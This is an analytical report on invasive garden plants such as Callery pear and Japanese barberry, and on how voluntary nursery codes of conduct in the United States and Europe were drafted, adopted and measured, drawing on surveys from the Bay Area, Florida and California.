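Callery pear (*Pyrus calleryana*), an Asian tree with white spring blossom, is the clearest case of a plant escaping after being sold. American researchers introduced it between 1908 and 1919 to breed disease resistance into edible pears. *Mitochondrial genome-derived microsatellites reveal genetic diversity and population structure in Callery pear populations* (Pokhrel, Hadziabdic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first ornamental cultivar, 'Bradford', went on sale in 1962 and quickly became one of the most widely planted street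 trees in the eastern United States.

The Callery pear is self-incompatible, so a tree can't set seed with its own pollen. Growers propagate each cultivar by grafting, so all true 'Bradford' trees are genetically identical and can't fertilise one another. People therefore thought at first that the cultivars were unlikely to invade.

Breeders then released at least 25 more cultivars. Pollen from one cultivar can fertilise another, as can pollen from some other pear species nearby. The rootstock of a grafted tree is genetically different from the top and may also sprout, flower and supply pollen. A cultivar that seemed sterile alone became fertile once a neighbour planted a different one.

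Birds eat the Callery pear's fruit and spread its seed, which can remain viable for up to 11 years. Pokhrel and colleagues report escaped trees in at least 40 states. Botanists first noted escapes in 1964, two years after 'Bradford' went on sale, so the earliest may have come from older plantings. Sapkota, Boggess and colleagues (2022), in *Microsatellite Loci Reveal High Genetic Diversity, Mutation, and Migration Rates*, write that escaped Callery pears are becoming one of the most common invasive trees in the eastern United States.

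Mislabelling may add to the problem, because a seller who promises to stock only a safe cultivar could unknowingly sell a different one. Pokhrel and colleagues found unexpected genetic diversity among samples of named cultivars. Mislabelling is one possible reason, though different maternal lineages or technical error could also explain it.

Birds spread the berries of Japanese barberry (*Berberis thunbergii*), a shrub that some American states now ban. Its cultivars differ in how much fruit they bear, and one with few berries is safer than one with many, but it isn't sterile. In the invented example above, suppose a new cultivar produces a tenth of the seed and each planting therefore has a tenth of the chance of founding a wild population. The risk from 1,000 plantings falls from 99.3% to 39.4%. If the cultivar's reputation for safety helps nurseries sell 10,000, the risk returns to 99.3%.

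Cogongrass (*Imperata cylindrica*) is still sold in the United States despite federal restrictions, and breeders market one cultivar as sterile. In UMass Amherst's *Invasive Plants Are Still for Sale as Garden Ornamentals, Research Shows*, the ecologist Evelyn Beaury says these plants "are not completely sterile and can still become invasive". The article gives no figures for how much seed they set. Cogongrass also spreads through underground stems, so even a cultivar that set no seed could escape.

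## What do the codes ask of the plant trade?

Both main codes ask nurseries to find out which of their plants are invasive, to stop selling those that experts and the trade agree are a threat, and to offer customers alternatives. Neither code lists plants that every nursery must drop. In the United States, these plants are chosen by regional agreement or by the nursery itself, and in Europe they are chosen through national codes and local charters. Neither code provides for inspections or penalties.

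### How the St. Louis Declaration came about

The Missouri Botanical Garden and the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, convened the December 2001 workshop to find voluntary ways to slow plant invasions. *The Workshop on Linking Ecology and Horticulture to Prevent Plant Invasions* (Missouri Botanical Garden, 2001) lists 54 participants. About ten came from nurseries or nursery associations, including trade bodies from Britain and Australia. Most of the others were botanists, ecologists, officials, landscape architects or garden club members. Nobody listed came from a hardware or garden-centre chain. The American Nursery and Landscape Association, a national trade body, sent a representative and helped sponsor the workshop.

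Participants first defined the problem, according to *Codes of Conduct*, a web page by The Nature Conservancy, the American conservation group that later signed businesses up. They then agreed on principles from which each interest group could write its own code, so nursery owners probably had a large say in the code for nurseries.

Growers and ecologists could both accept the workshop's findings. People move plants on an unprecedented scale, and farming and gardening depend on it. A small proportion of introduced species become invasive, and only in some regions. The harm may appear long after a species is introduced and far from the original site.

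Six principles follow, which the participants nicknamed the St. Louis Six:

1. People should introduce plants in a way that acknowledges and minimises unintended harm.
2. Prevention and management should fit national goals or standards while allowing for regional differences.
3. Prevention and early detection are the most cost-effective ways to deal with invasive plants.
4. Research, public education and professional training are essential, partly because they influence what customers want.
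5. The trade, scientists, gardeners, conservation groups and government have to work together.
6. A successful strategy will use every available tool, including codes of conduct, best practice and "appropriate regulation".

The sixth principle also describes codes as "an essential first step", so the drafters did not offer them as a complete substitute for law.

The declaration and its codes came out in February 2002, and a revised nursery code followed in April. The Council of Europe code, which reprints the revised version, dates the follow-up meeting at the Chicago Botanic Garden to 31 October 2002, so the revision came before that meeting. Organisations could endorse the codes online through the Missouri Botanical Garden's *Saint Louis Declaration* page. By 2006, 42 bodies had endorsed them, including many national nursery trade organisations. An association's endorsement did not commit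 its members to stop selling any plants.

### Codes for five groups

Besides the nursery code, the workshop produced codes for gardeners, landscape architects, government and botanic gardens. If people followed them, each group would put some pressure on the others. Gardeners would ask only for non-invasive plants and ask nurseries to sell nothing else. They would also remove invasive plants from their own land and stop swapping plants they know have invasive characteristics. Landscape architects would stop specifying species that are invasive in their region and would consider whether their plantings might spread beyond the site.

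The government code has 11 clauses. Agencies would require a risk assessment for any plant introduction that government leads or finances, which leaves out a private nursery's imports. They would also control invasive plants on public land, pay for research into control methods if budgets allowed, and enforce existing laws. Under another clause, government would provide a forum for regularly evaluating whether the codes work. None of the other four codes provides for such an evaluation.

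Under their voluntary code, botanic gardens would review every activity that might spread invasive plants, including seed sales and wreath-making workshops. They would assess new plants, consider removing invasive ones from their collections, and explain to visitors why they kept any. They would not distribute known invasive plants except for genuine research. The American Public Gardens Association's *Invasive Plant Species Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Botanic Gardens & Arboreta* (2002) records that the association endorsed the code the same month it came out.

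### The nursery code, clause by clause

The Nature Conservancy's *Voluntary Codes of Conduct For Nursery Professionals* sets out the nursery code's six clauses as a form, with examples of what a business might promise under each. The examples are suggestions, and some go further than the code.

Under Clause 1, before a nursery markets a plant species new to North America, it makes sure that the introducer or a qualified expert has assessed whether the plant is likely to become invasive. The assessment should consider the plant's characteristics and its record elsewhere in the world. The clause doesn't specify a test or a passing score. Read literally, it would let a nursery sell a plant even after finding it risky. The Nature Conservancy suggests a stricter promise to check each new plant against the local invasive plant list and not to sell it until it has been evaluated with a screening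 tool. The questionnaire that Conser and colleagues published in 2015 would now serve as that tool.

The clause also recommends watching the plant at the nursery before distributing it. This would catch only the fastest spreaders, because woody invaders usually take years or decades to begin spreading and few growers could afford to hold back a new shrub that long.

Under clause 2, a nursery works with regional experts to determine which species are or will become invasive in its region, and to identify alternatives. The Nature Conservancy suggests working with a local invasive plant network and finding a replacement for each plant the nursery drops. A nursery can identify current invaders, but identifying future ones is much harder, as the weak predictions from New Zealand's nursery catalogues show.

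Clause 3 asks nurseries to develop and promote alternatives through selection and breeding. A breeder could do this by developing a cultivar that passes a weed risk assessment. A shop that doesn't breed plants could order and promote ones that serve the same purpose in a garden as those it no longer sells.

Clause 4 is the only clause that requires a nursery to give up plants it already sells, and the only one the April revision changed. The February wording was "Phase out existing stocks of invasive species in your region." The April wording applies only where nursery associations, government, academia, and ecology and conservation organisations have agreed on specific species. Until they agree, a nursery can keep selling a plant known to be invasive and still comply with the clause. Because nursery associations are among those that must agree, the trade can delay its own obligation.

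The change has some merit. Under the February wording, each nursery had to guess whose definition of "invasive" applied. An agreed list would settle that and reassure growers that local competitors were being asked to drop the same plants.

The form that businesses filled in partly avoids the need for agreement by letting each nursery choose which plants to stop selling. Clause 4 of the Missouri Botanical Garden's *Voluntary Codes of Conduct For Nursery Professionals* (2002) contains a ready-made promise to stop selling certain plants "within one buying season", followed by five numbered spaces. The Nature Conservancy advises picking plants that are invasive where customers will grow them, and adds that participating businesses in an area need not all pick the same ones. If animals carry the fruit, a nursery may also want to restrict sales in a zone around the region at risk.

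The Nature Conservancy also recommends choosing plants whose withdrawal would most reduce the threat, especially those not yet widespread. This is good advice, since early withdrawals achieve the most. But it also recommends choosing plants "that will not be a burden to your business". A nursery's best-selling invasive shrub would cost it the most to withdraw, and probably also adds the most to propagule pressure. A business could keep its promise by filling the five spaces with slow sellers while continuing to sell the shrub.

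Clause 5 asks nurseries to obey the laws on importing and quarantining plants, which they have to do anyway. The Nature Conservancy gives no examples for it and calls it self-explanatory.

Under clause 6, nurseries encourage customers to use non-invasive plants and encourage garden writers to promote them. A business might put up a display, send articles to local newspapers and trade newsletters, or ask to appear on websites that list participants. These steps are inexpensive, and a nursery could take them without changing which plants it sells.

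### Joining the American scheme

According to The Nature Conservancy's *Using the Codes*, a business joined by writing down at least one way it would meet each clause. It discussed these statements with a local coordinator or the organisation's horticulture liaison, then submitted a final copy. Participants were to start keeping their promises on 1 January 2006. The Nature Conservancy would publish their names on its website and survey them a few times a year to learn how each was doing and whether codes were a workable solution.

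The surveys would have measured uptake but not compliance, since the published steps don't include checking the nurseries' stock. The steps also include no consequences for participants that broke their promises.

EPPO's *Voluntary codes of conduct in the USA* (2007) describes a plan for a core group of well-known firms to test the codes for three years. The organisers would then use the results to recruit other firms. They aimed to have a majority of the country's horticultural firms taking part within ten years, or by about 2017.

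### What the European code adds

Heywood and Brunel drafted the European code in 2008 for a meeting of the committee that oversees the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty. The Council of Europe and EPPO published it the following year. It has twelve headings and gives far more practical detail than the six American clauses. It is also aimed at more groups, including governments and aquarium businesses. According to a notice in the Council of Europe's 2011 edition, the opinions are the authors' own and need not reflect official policy.

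Businesses are expected to check the plants they sell, store or plan to introduce against lists of species known to be invasive in their own country, in the wider region or anywhere in the world. The 2008 text has an appendix headed as a list of invasive species, but it contains only references to other lists and databases. For a new plant that nobody has evaluated, the Council of Europe code encourages sellers to answer a few questions from EPPO's pest risk analysis, a procedure for deciding whether a species needs regulating. A quicker check is whether the plant has invaded places with a similar climate.

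These measures fail if a plant is sold under the wrong name. Traders have sold a water plant as *Cabomba asiatica*, a name that appears in no flora. It is probably *C. caroliniana*, which is invasive in Australia and Europe, but a shop that looked up *C. asiatica* would find no warning. Heywood and Brunel single out the seed lists that some 600 botanic gardens issue. These lists often contain misidentified plants and occasionally ones that don't exist.

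The European code says suppliers should agree to destroy their stocks of any species found to be a threat locally or nationally, and stop selling it. This is stricter than the American "phase out", which would let a nursery sell its remaining stock. But the European code also offers an alternative, which is that suppliers should "at least" give advice on proper use and disposal. A garden centre could therefore keep selling an invasive plant if it gave customers this advice.

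Retailers in Picardy, in northern France, made a firmer commitment. Under a charter, they promised a regional botanical institute that they would withdraw 12 highly invasive plants within six months, including tree of heaven, giant hogweed and floating pennywort. The charter provided only for warning labels on 11 others, including butterfly bush and pampas grass, whose popularity with gardeners may be why they stayed on sale. Himalayan balsam also got a label in Picardy, but Britain's Royal Horticultural Society keeps it out of its plant centres. Since 2004 the society has also barred exhibitors from selling or showing it and six other invasive plants at its shows.

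**Labelling.** Every plant on sale should carry its correct scientific name and its common name. For a potentially invasive plant, the label should also state where the plant comes from, whether it can escape from gardens and where it is invasive. It may include advice such as cutting the stems after flowering. Heywood and Brunel's model label for *Rosa rugosa*, a rose from eastern Asia, tells buyers not to plant it in or near dunes and to make sure it does not escape.

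Some of this advice is useful. A buyer can easily avoid planting a rose beside a dune. Making sure that it never escapes is harder, because few gardeners can control where birds drop its seeds. If the house is sold, the new owner may also never see the label.

Garden centres should suggest replacements for invasive plants, which may be native plants or harmless exotic ones. In 2003, researchers and nurseries in the south of France produced a booklet on the 15 most invasive plants of the French Mediterranean, with substitutes for each, such as Persian lilac for butterfly bush. Heywood and Brunel warn that a safe substitute in one country may be invasive in another.

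**Waste.** Nurseries should never dump plant waste in the countryside. If it may contain invasive plants, they should treat it on site in line with national rules, take it to an approved facility or pay a specialist contractor. Composting does not reliably destroy Japanese knotweed, so burning may be necessary. Water plants can be composted and buried, or dried first. Their packaging and the water they travelled in may also carry living fragments.

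**Production.** The code gives detailed advice on keeping unwanted plants out of nurseries. Growers should keep imported plants apart from local ones, inspect topsoil on delivery, put a cover between pots and the ground, and clean tools and boots. Growers of water plants should rinse them under high pressure before packing and keep invasive and harmless species in separate tanks. These precautions address contaminants like the *Erigeron* that reached Kyrgyzstan among nursery plants. The St. Louis nursery code contains no such advice.

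The remaining headings cover obeying the law, working with conservation bodies, public planting, publicity and climate change. Municipal parks departments should draw up lists of species to leave out of large plantings, as the town of Sète in France has done. Nurseries should print warnings in catalogues and on seed packets. Plants that barely survive in parts of Europe today may flourish and become invasive there as the climate changes, but the heading on climate change includes no particular action.

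### From a European text to national codes

Heywood and Brunel wrote a model code for each country to adapt. EPPO's *Code of Conduct on Invasive Alien Plants and Horticulture* (2008) explains that EPPO prepared shorter guidelines for national plant protection organisations to use in talks with the nursery industry. A national code could then include the list of species that the European code lacked.

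In June 2011, EPPO, the Council of Europe and the European Environment Agency sent a questionnaire to 50 national plant protection organisations and to ministries to find out how far the Code of conduct had been implemented (EPPO, *Results of the survey on the implementation of the Code of conduct*, 2011).

Countries were at very different stages in developing codes. Great Britain already had codes, and the government reissued the 2005 code for England and Wales in April 2011 to take account of the European one (EPPO, *Great Britain*). Ireland was revising a 2008 code that covered the Republic and Northern Ireland (EPPO, *Ireland and Northern Ireland*, 2011). Denmark was still drafting its code, with the national organisations of nurseries and retailers involved (EPPO, *Denmark*, 2011). In Belgium, the AlterIAS project developed a code in round-table discussions with the trade.

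Elsewhere, governments started from the European text. EPPO's *Slovenia* reports that the country's environment ministry translated it, distributed it to nurseries and held a workshop. Malta published an abridged version with local information, which appears on the page *Code of conduct* by ERA, its environment authority. Poland translated the code in 2010 and then used it in drafting a law to restrict the import, possession and trade of invasive species, according to EPPO's *Poland* (2011).

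These answers show that several governments took the code seriously. They describe translation, drafting and publicity, but a country could do all three without any nursery changing what it sold.

### The code for botanic gardens

The 2009 code was not addressed to botanic gardens, although they had introduced some of Europe's worst invaders. Heywood and Suzanne Sharrock wrote a separate code for them in 2013. EPPO's *European Code of conduct for botanic gardens on invasive alien species* (2014) summarises its recommendations. Under the code, gardens should audit their collections for invasion risk, watch for signs of spread, and control or remove plants as soon as they confirm them to be invasive. They should not offer seed of invasive or potentially invasive plants freely in their seed lists or sell such plants in their shops. The provision on shops is firmer than the one for commercial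 garden centres, which allows them to advise customers instead. Brundu and Richardson (2016) describe a code on planted forests, with 14 principles, that the Council of Europe added later.

### The two trade codes compared

| | St. Louis nursery code, April 2002 | European code, 2008 text |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Participants in the St. Louis workshop, including nursery owners and trade associations | Heywood and Brunel, for the Council of Europe and EPPO |
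| Addressee | Nursery professionals; four other groups have their own codes | Governments, the horticultural trade, landscape architects and municipal departments |
| Named species | None; the sign-up form has five spaces for the nursery to fill in | No list that all must follow; species appear as examples |
| Deadlines | None in the code; one buying season on the sign-up form | None; the six months in Picardy is an example |
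| Reporting | None in the code; The Nature Conservancy planned surveys of participants | None for businesses |
| Audit | None | None; the authors suggest certification as a future possibility |
| Penalty | None | None |

Nurseries that adopt either code must still obey existing laws and could face penalties for breaking them. Judging by the codes' text alone, critics who consider the lack of audits a basic flaw have a strong case, because customers cannot tell a nursery that follows either code from one that only claims to.

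### Why the drafters chose a voluntary instrument

The St. Louis drafters wanted each group to govern itself. According to the Missouri Botanical Garden, this approach had already worked on other problems, but its use against invasive plants was new. The drafters argued that codes encourage initiative, help people exchange information and limit the cost of regulation. They also thought that education should accompany the codes, and they accepted that government might have to regulate if voluntary efforts were insufficient. They did not say how long to wait or what result would count as insufficient.

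The Council of Europe code goes further and cites a belief that self-regulation is likely to work better than any legally binding scheme. Heywood and Brunel attribute this belief to "some" and support it with reasons drawn from American research:

- Garden plants are mostly non-essential goods, and a nursery can often replace an invasive one with something equally attractive.
- Nurseries deal closely with their customers and are highly visible to the public.
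- Many businesses want an environmentally friendly image.
- The threat of more government regulation gives the trade a motive to act first.

They also expected that the trade would "surely wish to engage" if it properly understood the damage. EPPO added that nurseries might make money by selling the substitutes.

The argument about substitutes is the strongest of these. A gardener who wants a flowering shrub can usually choose from many, so a shop that drops one may lose little. The argument is weaker for a grower who has spent years raising that shrub to saleable size.

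The arguments about image apply best to retailers. Few gardeners know the names of the breeders, growers and wholesalers further up the supply chain. Even in a garden centre, customers can reward good behaviour only if they know which plants are invasive and which businesses have stopped selling them. The threat of regulation motivates the trade only as long as businesses believe that government will act, so a code that reassures politicians could remove the pressure to follow it.

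The Australian government and the national nursery association drafted a strategy after long consultation with the industry, and tried to take 52 garden plants off sale by voluntary agreement. The attempt failed, largely because nursery associations in some states did not support it. Heywood and Brunel took this as evidence that voluntary schemes need adequate steps to ensure that businesses take part, not as an argument against such schemes.

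Their most concrete proposal for such a step was an international standard for trade in invasive plants. National bodies would certify businesses that met it, and those businesses could print a symbol on their plant labels and stationery. Customers could then recognise a participating nursery, and someone would have to check its conduct before certifying it. In the code itself, certification is only a possible future benefit, and a business could follow all twelve headings without it.

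## Did American nurseries adopt the St. Louis code?

Three years after the St. Louis code came out, few nurseries in the San Francisco Bay Area had heard of it. Many said they already did some of what it recommends, but most of these nurseries didn't know about the code. Some state programmes took the narrower approach of agreeing on particular plants that nurseries should stop selling. Florida's agreement had no visible effect on what was for sale. In California, where volunteers check the shelves, the share of stores selling a listed plant fell by more than half in seven years.

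### What Bay Area nurseries knew and did

For *Preventing horticultural introductions of invasive plants* (2007), Burt, Muir and colleagues telephoned nurseries in the nine Bay Area counties in March 2005. They listed more than 400 from online directories and called 207 in random order. After they excluded businesses that had closed, did not answer, did not speak English or were highly specialised, 122 remained. They reached an owner, manager or plant buyer at 74 of these, and 54 agreed to take part.

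The callers said only that a group at the University of California, Davis, was surveying nursery professionals, so nobody could decline on the basis of the topic. They asked about each practice the St. Louis code recommends before mentioning the code itself.

All 54 respondents had heard the term "invasive species", and 93% agreed that invasive plants are an important environmental concern. Most (81%) also agreed that nurseries sell plants that are or may become invasive, and respondents thought growers, wholesalers and retailers had more responsibility for prevention than government, scientists or consumers. But only four people (7%) had heard of the code.

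Burt and colleagues turned the nursery code into seven practices and asked whether each respondent had done them or would do them.

| Practice | Have done it | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate whether plants are likely to become invasive | 35% | 31% |
| Monitor plants for signs of invasiveness | 31% | 30% |
| Ask experts which plants are or might become invasive | 35% | 41% |
| Ask experts about alternatives | 26% | 56% |
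| Try to breed alternatives | 0% | 6% |
| Phase out plants that nursery associations and scientists call invasive | 39% | 46% |
| Encourage customers to use non-invasive plants | 69% | 20% |

Talking to customers, the most common practice, is also one of the cheapest. The zero for breeding is weaker evidence of poor adoption than it seems, because only 9% of the nurseries bred any plants.

On average, respondents had adopted 2.4 of the seven practices. About 83% had adopted at least one and 39% at least three, but nobody had adopted all seven. *Invasive Plants For Sale!*, a slide presentation by Burt, Muir and colleagues on the same survey, gives an average of 4.6 when it also counts practices that respondents said they would be willing to adopt.

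Twenty-one nurseries (39%) said they had phased out invasive plants, which is the result that matters most for plant invasions. Only four respondents knew of the code, so at least 17 of the 21 acted without knowing it existed, and it would be wrong to credit the code with most of these withdrawals. The nurseries may have heard about particular plants from customers, suppliers or a trade association.

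Nobody checked the answers against the nurseries' stock, either. A nursery that had dropped one invasive shrub and kept five others could truthfully say it had phased out invasive plants. The slides also cite a 2004 count by the California Invasive Plant Council, in which 18 of 25 Bay Area wholesalers carried at least one invasive plant. The count used a different sample, but it is a reason not to treat the 39% as a measure of compliance.

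### Which nurseries did more

Burt and colleagues used a linear model to look for characteristics that went with doing more of the seven practices. The model explained 27% of the variation between respondents, and three characteristics were statistically significant:

- **Awareness.** People who agreed more strongly that invasive plants are harmful and an important concern reported more practices.
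- **Trade associations.** So did people who were more involved in trade associations, for example by attending meetings or reading association literature.
- **Growing plants.** Nurseries that grew some of their own stock reported more than those that only resold plants, perhaps because several of the practices suit growers better.

Respondents who blamed the trade for plant invasions did not report significantly more practices than other respondents. Neither the size of the business nor whether it sold retail or wholesale made a significant difference, although Burt and colleagues had expected retailers to do more because the public sees them.

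These results are tentative. The model included six characteristics and 54 people, and awareness barely reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.045). Nearly everyone agreed that invasive plants were a problem, so the result depends on small differences between people who mostly held the same view. The link with trade associations could also run in either direction, since people who care about the trade's reputation may be more likely to go to meetings. The same characteristics did not predict how willing respondents were to adopt the practices.

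Respondents then heard a list of possible incentives and obstacles and said which applied to them.

| Incentive | Cited by | Obstacle | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the environment | 91% | Lack of information | 66% |
| A green business image | 75% | Limited personnel | 60% |
| Consumer demand | 70% | Too time-consuming | 58% |
| If other nurseries were doing it | 53% | Too expensive | 38% |
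| Pressure from employees | 45% | Lack of incentive | 36% |
| Preventing government regulation | 42% | Other environmental concerns matter more | 28% |
| | | Lack of interest | 19% |
| | | It won't help to prevent invasions | 15% |
| | | Other nurseries aren't doing it | 11% |

Burt and colleagues conclude from the ranking that nursery professionals claim strong environmental motives and that purely commercial incentives matter least. This seems too generous. A green image and consumer demand, which ranked second and third, are both commercial reasons, and few people would tell a university researcher that they are unconcerned about the environment.

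Avoiding regulation came last, although Heywood and Brunel gave the threat of regulation as one of their main reasons for expecting voluntary codes to work. That threat may still influence trade associations, which deal with legislators, more than it influences garden centre managers.

### How much the survey can support

Because the sample was small, with four of 54 people knowing of the code, the true share of Bay Area nurseries that knew of it could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 18%. The 73% response rate counts only nurseries where the callers reached the right person. The rate was 44% of all 122 eligible nurseries, and the ones they missed were probably busier. Even so, no reasonable correction to the 7% figure would show that knowledge of the code was widespread.

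The Bay Area is also just one region, with a reputation for environmental activism. Burt and colleagues had expected its nurseries to know more about the code than nurseries elsewhere, and they write that if codes can't succeed there, they are unlikely to succeed more widely. It is reasonable to guess that awareness was no higher in most of the country.

The survey came somewhat too early to be a fair test of the code. The Nature Conservancy did not expect participants in its sign-up scheme to start keeping their promises until January 2006, ten months after the survey. The 7% therefore reflects what endorsements and publicity had achieved before anyone systematically recruited nurseries, and doesn't measure how well that recruitment went.

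Burt and colleagues were cautiously optimistic. Most respondents said they would do more, and 52% said that hearing about the code during the call made them more likely to adopt its practices. The obstacle they cited most was a lack of information, which outreach can supply. The team doubted that trade associations could do this outreach alone, because only about half the respondents belonged to one. It suggested adding invasiveness ratings to popular reference books such as the *Sunset Western Garden Book*, which 72% of the respondents who made their own plant labels used as a source.

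However, promises made over the telephone are easy to make, and the 52% were answering the people who had just told them about the code. A better test is whether nurseries stop selling specific plants when their trade association tells them to.

### Florida's list of 45 plants

Florida's growers had agreed on such a list before the St. Louis workshop met. The Florida Nurserymen and Growers Association, which had more than 2,200 members, announced a voluntary ban on 11 plants in 1999. In March 2001 its board voted unanimously to urge the industry to stop propagating, selling and using another 34, according to Lawn & Landscape's *FNGA Urges Florida Industry To Phase Out 34 Invasive Plants*. The association had negotiated the list with a group of wholesale growers and the Florida Exotic Pest Plant Council, a body of land managers and researchers, and the state agriculture department had overseen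 the talks.

The agreement was separate from the St. Louis code, but it closely resembles what the revised clause 4 requires before a nursery has to give up a plant. The negotiators chose species that had established in natural areas and were generally not economically significant to the industry. State agencies had already prohibited four of the 45.

Caton (2005), in *Availability in Florida nurseries of invasive plants*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, checked whether dealers had stopped selling the plants. He compared a 1999 edition of a wholesale catalogue with listings from more than 1,100 advertisers to its editions of April to October 2004. Dealers offered 18 of the 45 species in each year, and the number of dealers offering at least one of them rose from 76 to 81.

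Caton also searched the internet and found 22 more Florida dealers and eight more species. In all, 26 of the 45 species (58%) were still for sale in 2004, including carrotwood, a tree that state law prohibited. He found no evidence that the list had reduced the trade in these plants.

Later accounts have made his result sound worse than it was. The number of nurseries carrying at least one listed plant rose only 7%, from 76 to 81, though Burt and colleagues write that it "substantially increased". The number of association members among them did rise sharply, from 26 to 47, while non-members fell from 50 to 34.

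Even that increase is uncertain. Caton used the association's 2004–05 membership to classify the 1999 dealers as well. A member that sold a listed plant in 1999 and then closed or left the association would count as a non-member, which makes the 1999 figure for members too low. He also appears to have searched several editions for 2004 but only one for 1999, so dealers had more chances to appear in the later count.

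Most of the dealers behind these totals changed between 1999 and 2004. Only 19 of the 76 dealers from 1999 still offered a listed plant in the 2004 catalogue. The other 57 had dropped the plants, stopped advertising them or gone out of business, and 62 others had replaced them. Some of the 57 may have dropped the plants because of the list, but Caton points out that nobody records such decisions and that only a survey of dealers could reveal them.

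Caton also found small signs of improvement. The number of catalogue dealers offering more than one listed species fell from ten to five, although one association member increased the number it offered from seven to ten. Caton counted listings, not sales, and the catalogue he used covered only a small share of the state's roughly 17,500 licensed growers and dealers. He thought the study almost certainly underestimated how widely the plants were available.

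Even with these reservations, the result is discouraging. Florida's industry had negotiated the list itself and mostly agreed to give up plants that earned it little. If the agreement had worked well, members should have been selling fewer of them three years later. The association publicised the list mainly in 2001, offered members no reward for following it, and did not assess the programme or collect data on what members sold.

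### California's store surveys

PlantRight, a voluntary programme in California, asks stores to change what they sell and also checks them. The nonprofit Sustainable Conservation began it in 2005, and a steering committee from the trade, government, universities and conservation groups helped set it up. Its managers told the trade magazine Nursery Management that participating retailers train their staff and pledge not to sell any plant on PlantRight's list, including plants added later.

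At the time of the interview, around 2019, PlantRight had 23 retail partners with 379 stores. Most of the stores belonged to Home Depot and Lowe's. Recruiting chains is efficient because one head office can change what hundreds of stores sell, but it leaves out many small nurseries.

Volunteers found the plants most often in those small nurseries. For PlantRight's *Spring Retail Nursery Survey* (2011), the organisers drew a random sample of 251 stores from about 3,100 in the state, and volunteers visited 226 of them. They found at least one of the 19 listed plants in 30% of the stores they visited. The figure was 39% for small and independent retailers and 9% for big-box stores (large chain outlets such as Home Depot). The year before, volunteers had found listed plants in 16 of 73 nurseries, but PlantRight's *Spring Retail Nursery Survey* (2010) describes those results as not statistically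 significant.

PlantRight has since added plants to the list and removed others. *Spring Nursery Survey 2021* (Stubblefield, 2021) gives the share of stores selling plants from the original list, plants added later, and any listed plant that is invasive locally.

| Year | Original plants | Added plants | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| 2015 | 12% | 30% | 35% |
| 2016 | 13% | 27% | 31% |
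| 2017 | 11% | 24% | 29% |
| 2021 | 6% | 19% | 20% |

Between 2017 and 2021, the share of independent retailers selling a listed plant fell from 53% to 30%. Among big-box stores, the share fell from 3% to zero. Among small chains, it barely changed, from 48% to 47%, but the 2021 survey included only 17 of their stores.

Big-box stores fell from 48% of the sample in 2017 to 36% in 2021, so the overall decline didn't come from visiting more of them. With the 2017 mix of stores, the overall figure for 2021 would have been about 17% instead of 20%.

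Mexican feathergrass (*Stipa tenuissima*) provides the best evidence that the programme itself made a difference. PlantRight added it to the list in 2014, when 39% of nurseries sold it. By 2017 only 22% did, according to the UC Master Gardener Program's *PlantRight* (2020). Unlike many of Florida's 45, this was a popular plant, and PlantRight had measured its availability at the time of listing. Gardeners may simply have lost interest in it, though, and ruling that out would take figures for another state or for similar grasses that stayed off the list.

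PlantRight's count of plants it has "retired" is weaker evidence. PlantRight considers removing a plant from its list once fewer than 1% of surveyed nurseries have sold it for three years in a row, and it had retired 15 by the end of the 2015 survey season, according to Sustainable Conservation. But in 2011 volunteers already could not find eight of the original 19 plants in any store. Some of those may have disappeared because of PlantRight's early work, and others may never have been common. Retired plants also drop out of the survey, so the recent figures miss any store that still sells one.

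According to PlantRight's web page *What is an invasive plant?*, seven of the original 19 plants are still commonly sold. The 2021 survey covered seven listed plants, but only four of them (highway iceplant, pampas grass, green fountain grass and periwinkle) were on the 2011 list of 19. The web page probably gives the length of the current list instead of the number of original plants left on it.

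It is less obvious how the programme could have influenced independent nurseries, since most partner stores belong to large chains. In the interview, Chris Zanobini, who heads the trade association Plant California Alliance, said that growers stop producing a plant if retailers stop ordering it, which might make it harder for independent nurseries to buy. He added that some Californian growers may still raise listed plants for sale in places where they are not invasive.

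Like old nursery catalogues, the surveys record which plants a store offers, not how many it sells. They are still much better evidence than telephone answers, because the surveyors checked in person what was on offer.

In 2019 Sustainable Conservation handed the programme, along with its list and survey, to Plant California Alliance (Sustainable Conservation, *Invasive-Plants Campaign Caps Off a Successful Career with a New Home*, 2019). The trade therefore now runs the survey of its own stores, though volunteers from the University of California's Master Gardener programme still do the counting, which provides some independence. They were due to carry out the latest survey between 22 June and 17 July 2026, with money from a nursery industry foundation (UC Master Gardener Program, 2026).

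### Connecticut's barberry cultivars

The Connecticut Nursery and Landscape Association announced that the state's growers had agreed to withdraw a more valuable group of plants, 25 cultivars of Japanese barberry, between July 2010 and June 2013. Japanese barberry was then among the state's 25 most popular landscape plants. The association put the cultivars' combined wholesale and retail value at more than $7 million a year, according to Nursery Management's *Connecticut barberry phase out* (2010).

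The growers acted partly because of the threat of legislation. About ten years earlier, state legislators had considered banning whole species, including barberry, without asking whether some cultivars might be safer. Mark Brand and his team at the University of Connecticut then spent seven years measuring how much seed different cultivars produced.

The industry used the results to decide which cultivars to drop. Of the 25 it dropped, 13 produced more seed than the wild type and 12 produced less, according to *Connecticut nurseries voluntarily ban barberry species*. Growers kept at least 18 others that were in the lowest 10% for seed production. This was more careful than banning every barberry or letting each nursery guess which ones were safe.

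The association also recognised that growers in other states could undercut its members. Its director told the state's Invasive Plants Council that the association would support making the withdrawal law after three years if those growers did not honour it, according to Nursery Management's *Connecticut phases out barberry plants*.

It is unclear how many nurseries complied. In *Connecticut's barberry phase-out continues*, written about two years in, the association's director, Heffernan, reminded growers of the deadline and directed them to the lists of banned and permitted cultivars, but gave no figures for how many had stopped selling the banned ones. The case is good evidence that a trade association will sometimes agree to give up profitable plants, but it provides little evidence of whether its members did so.

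Connecticut went beyond the voluntary withdrawal in 2025, when it passed a law that will ban the sale of Japanese barberry from 1 October 2028, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Adding Certain Plants to the Invasive Plants List* (2025). The ban names the species, so it could end sales of the cultivars that growers kept in 2010. Officials are considering exemptions for sterile or nearly sterile cultivars of some banned plants, as the Connecticut Invasive Plants Council's *Invasive Plants Council Twenty-third Annual Report* (2025) notes. The law doesn't prove that growers broke their promise, since barberries already in gardens would have kept spreading even if growers had kept it.

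### Who looks after the St. Louis code now?

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the St. Louis code or measures how many nurseries follow it. In 2006 the Center for Plant Conservation, a network of botanic gardens, kept the list of organisations that had endorsed the code, and in 2007 Burt and colleagues directed readers to the centre's website for the text. The Nature Conservancy had planned regular surveys of the businesses that signed up, but it is unclear whether it completed them.

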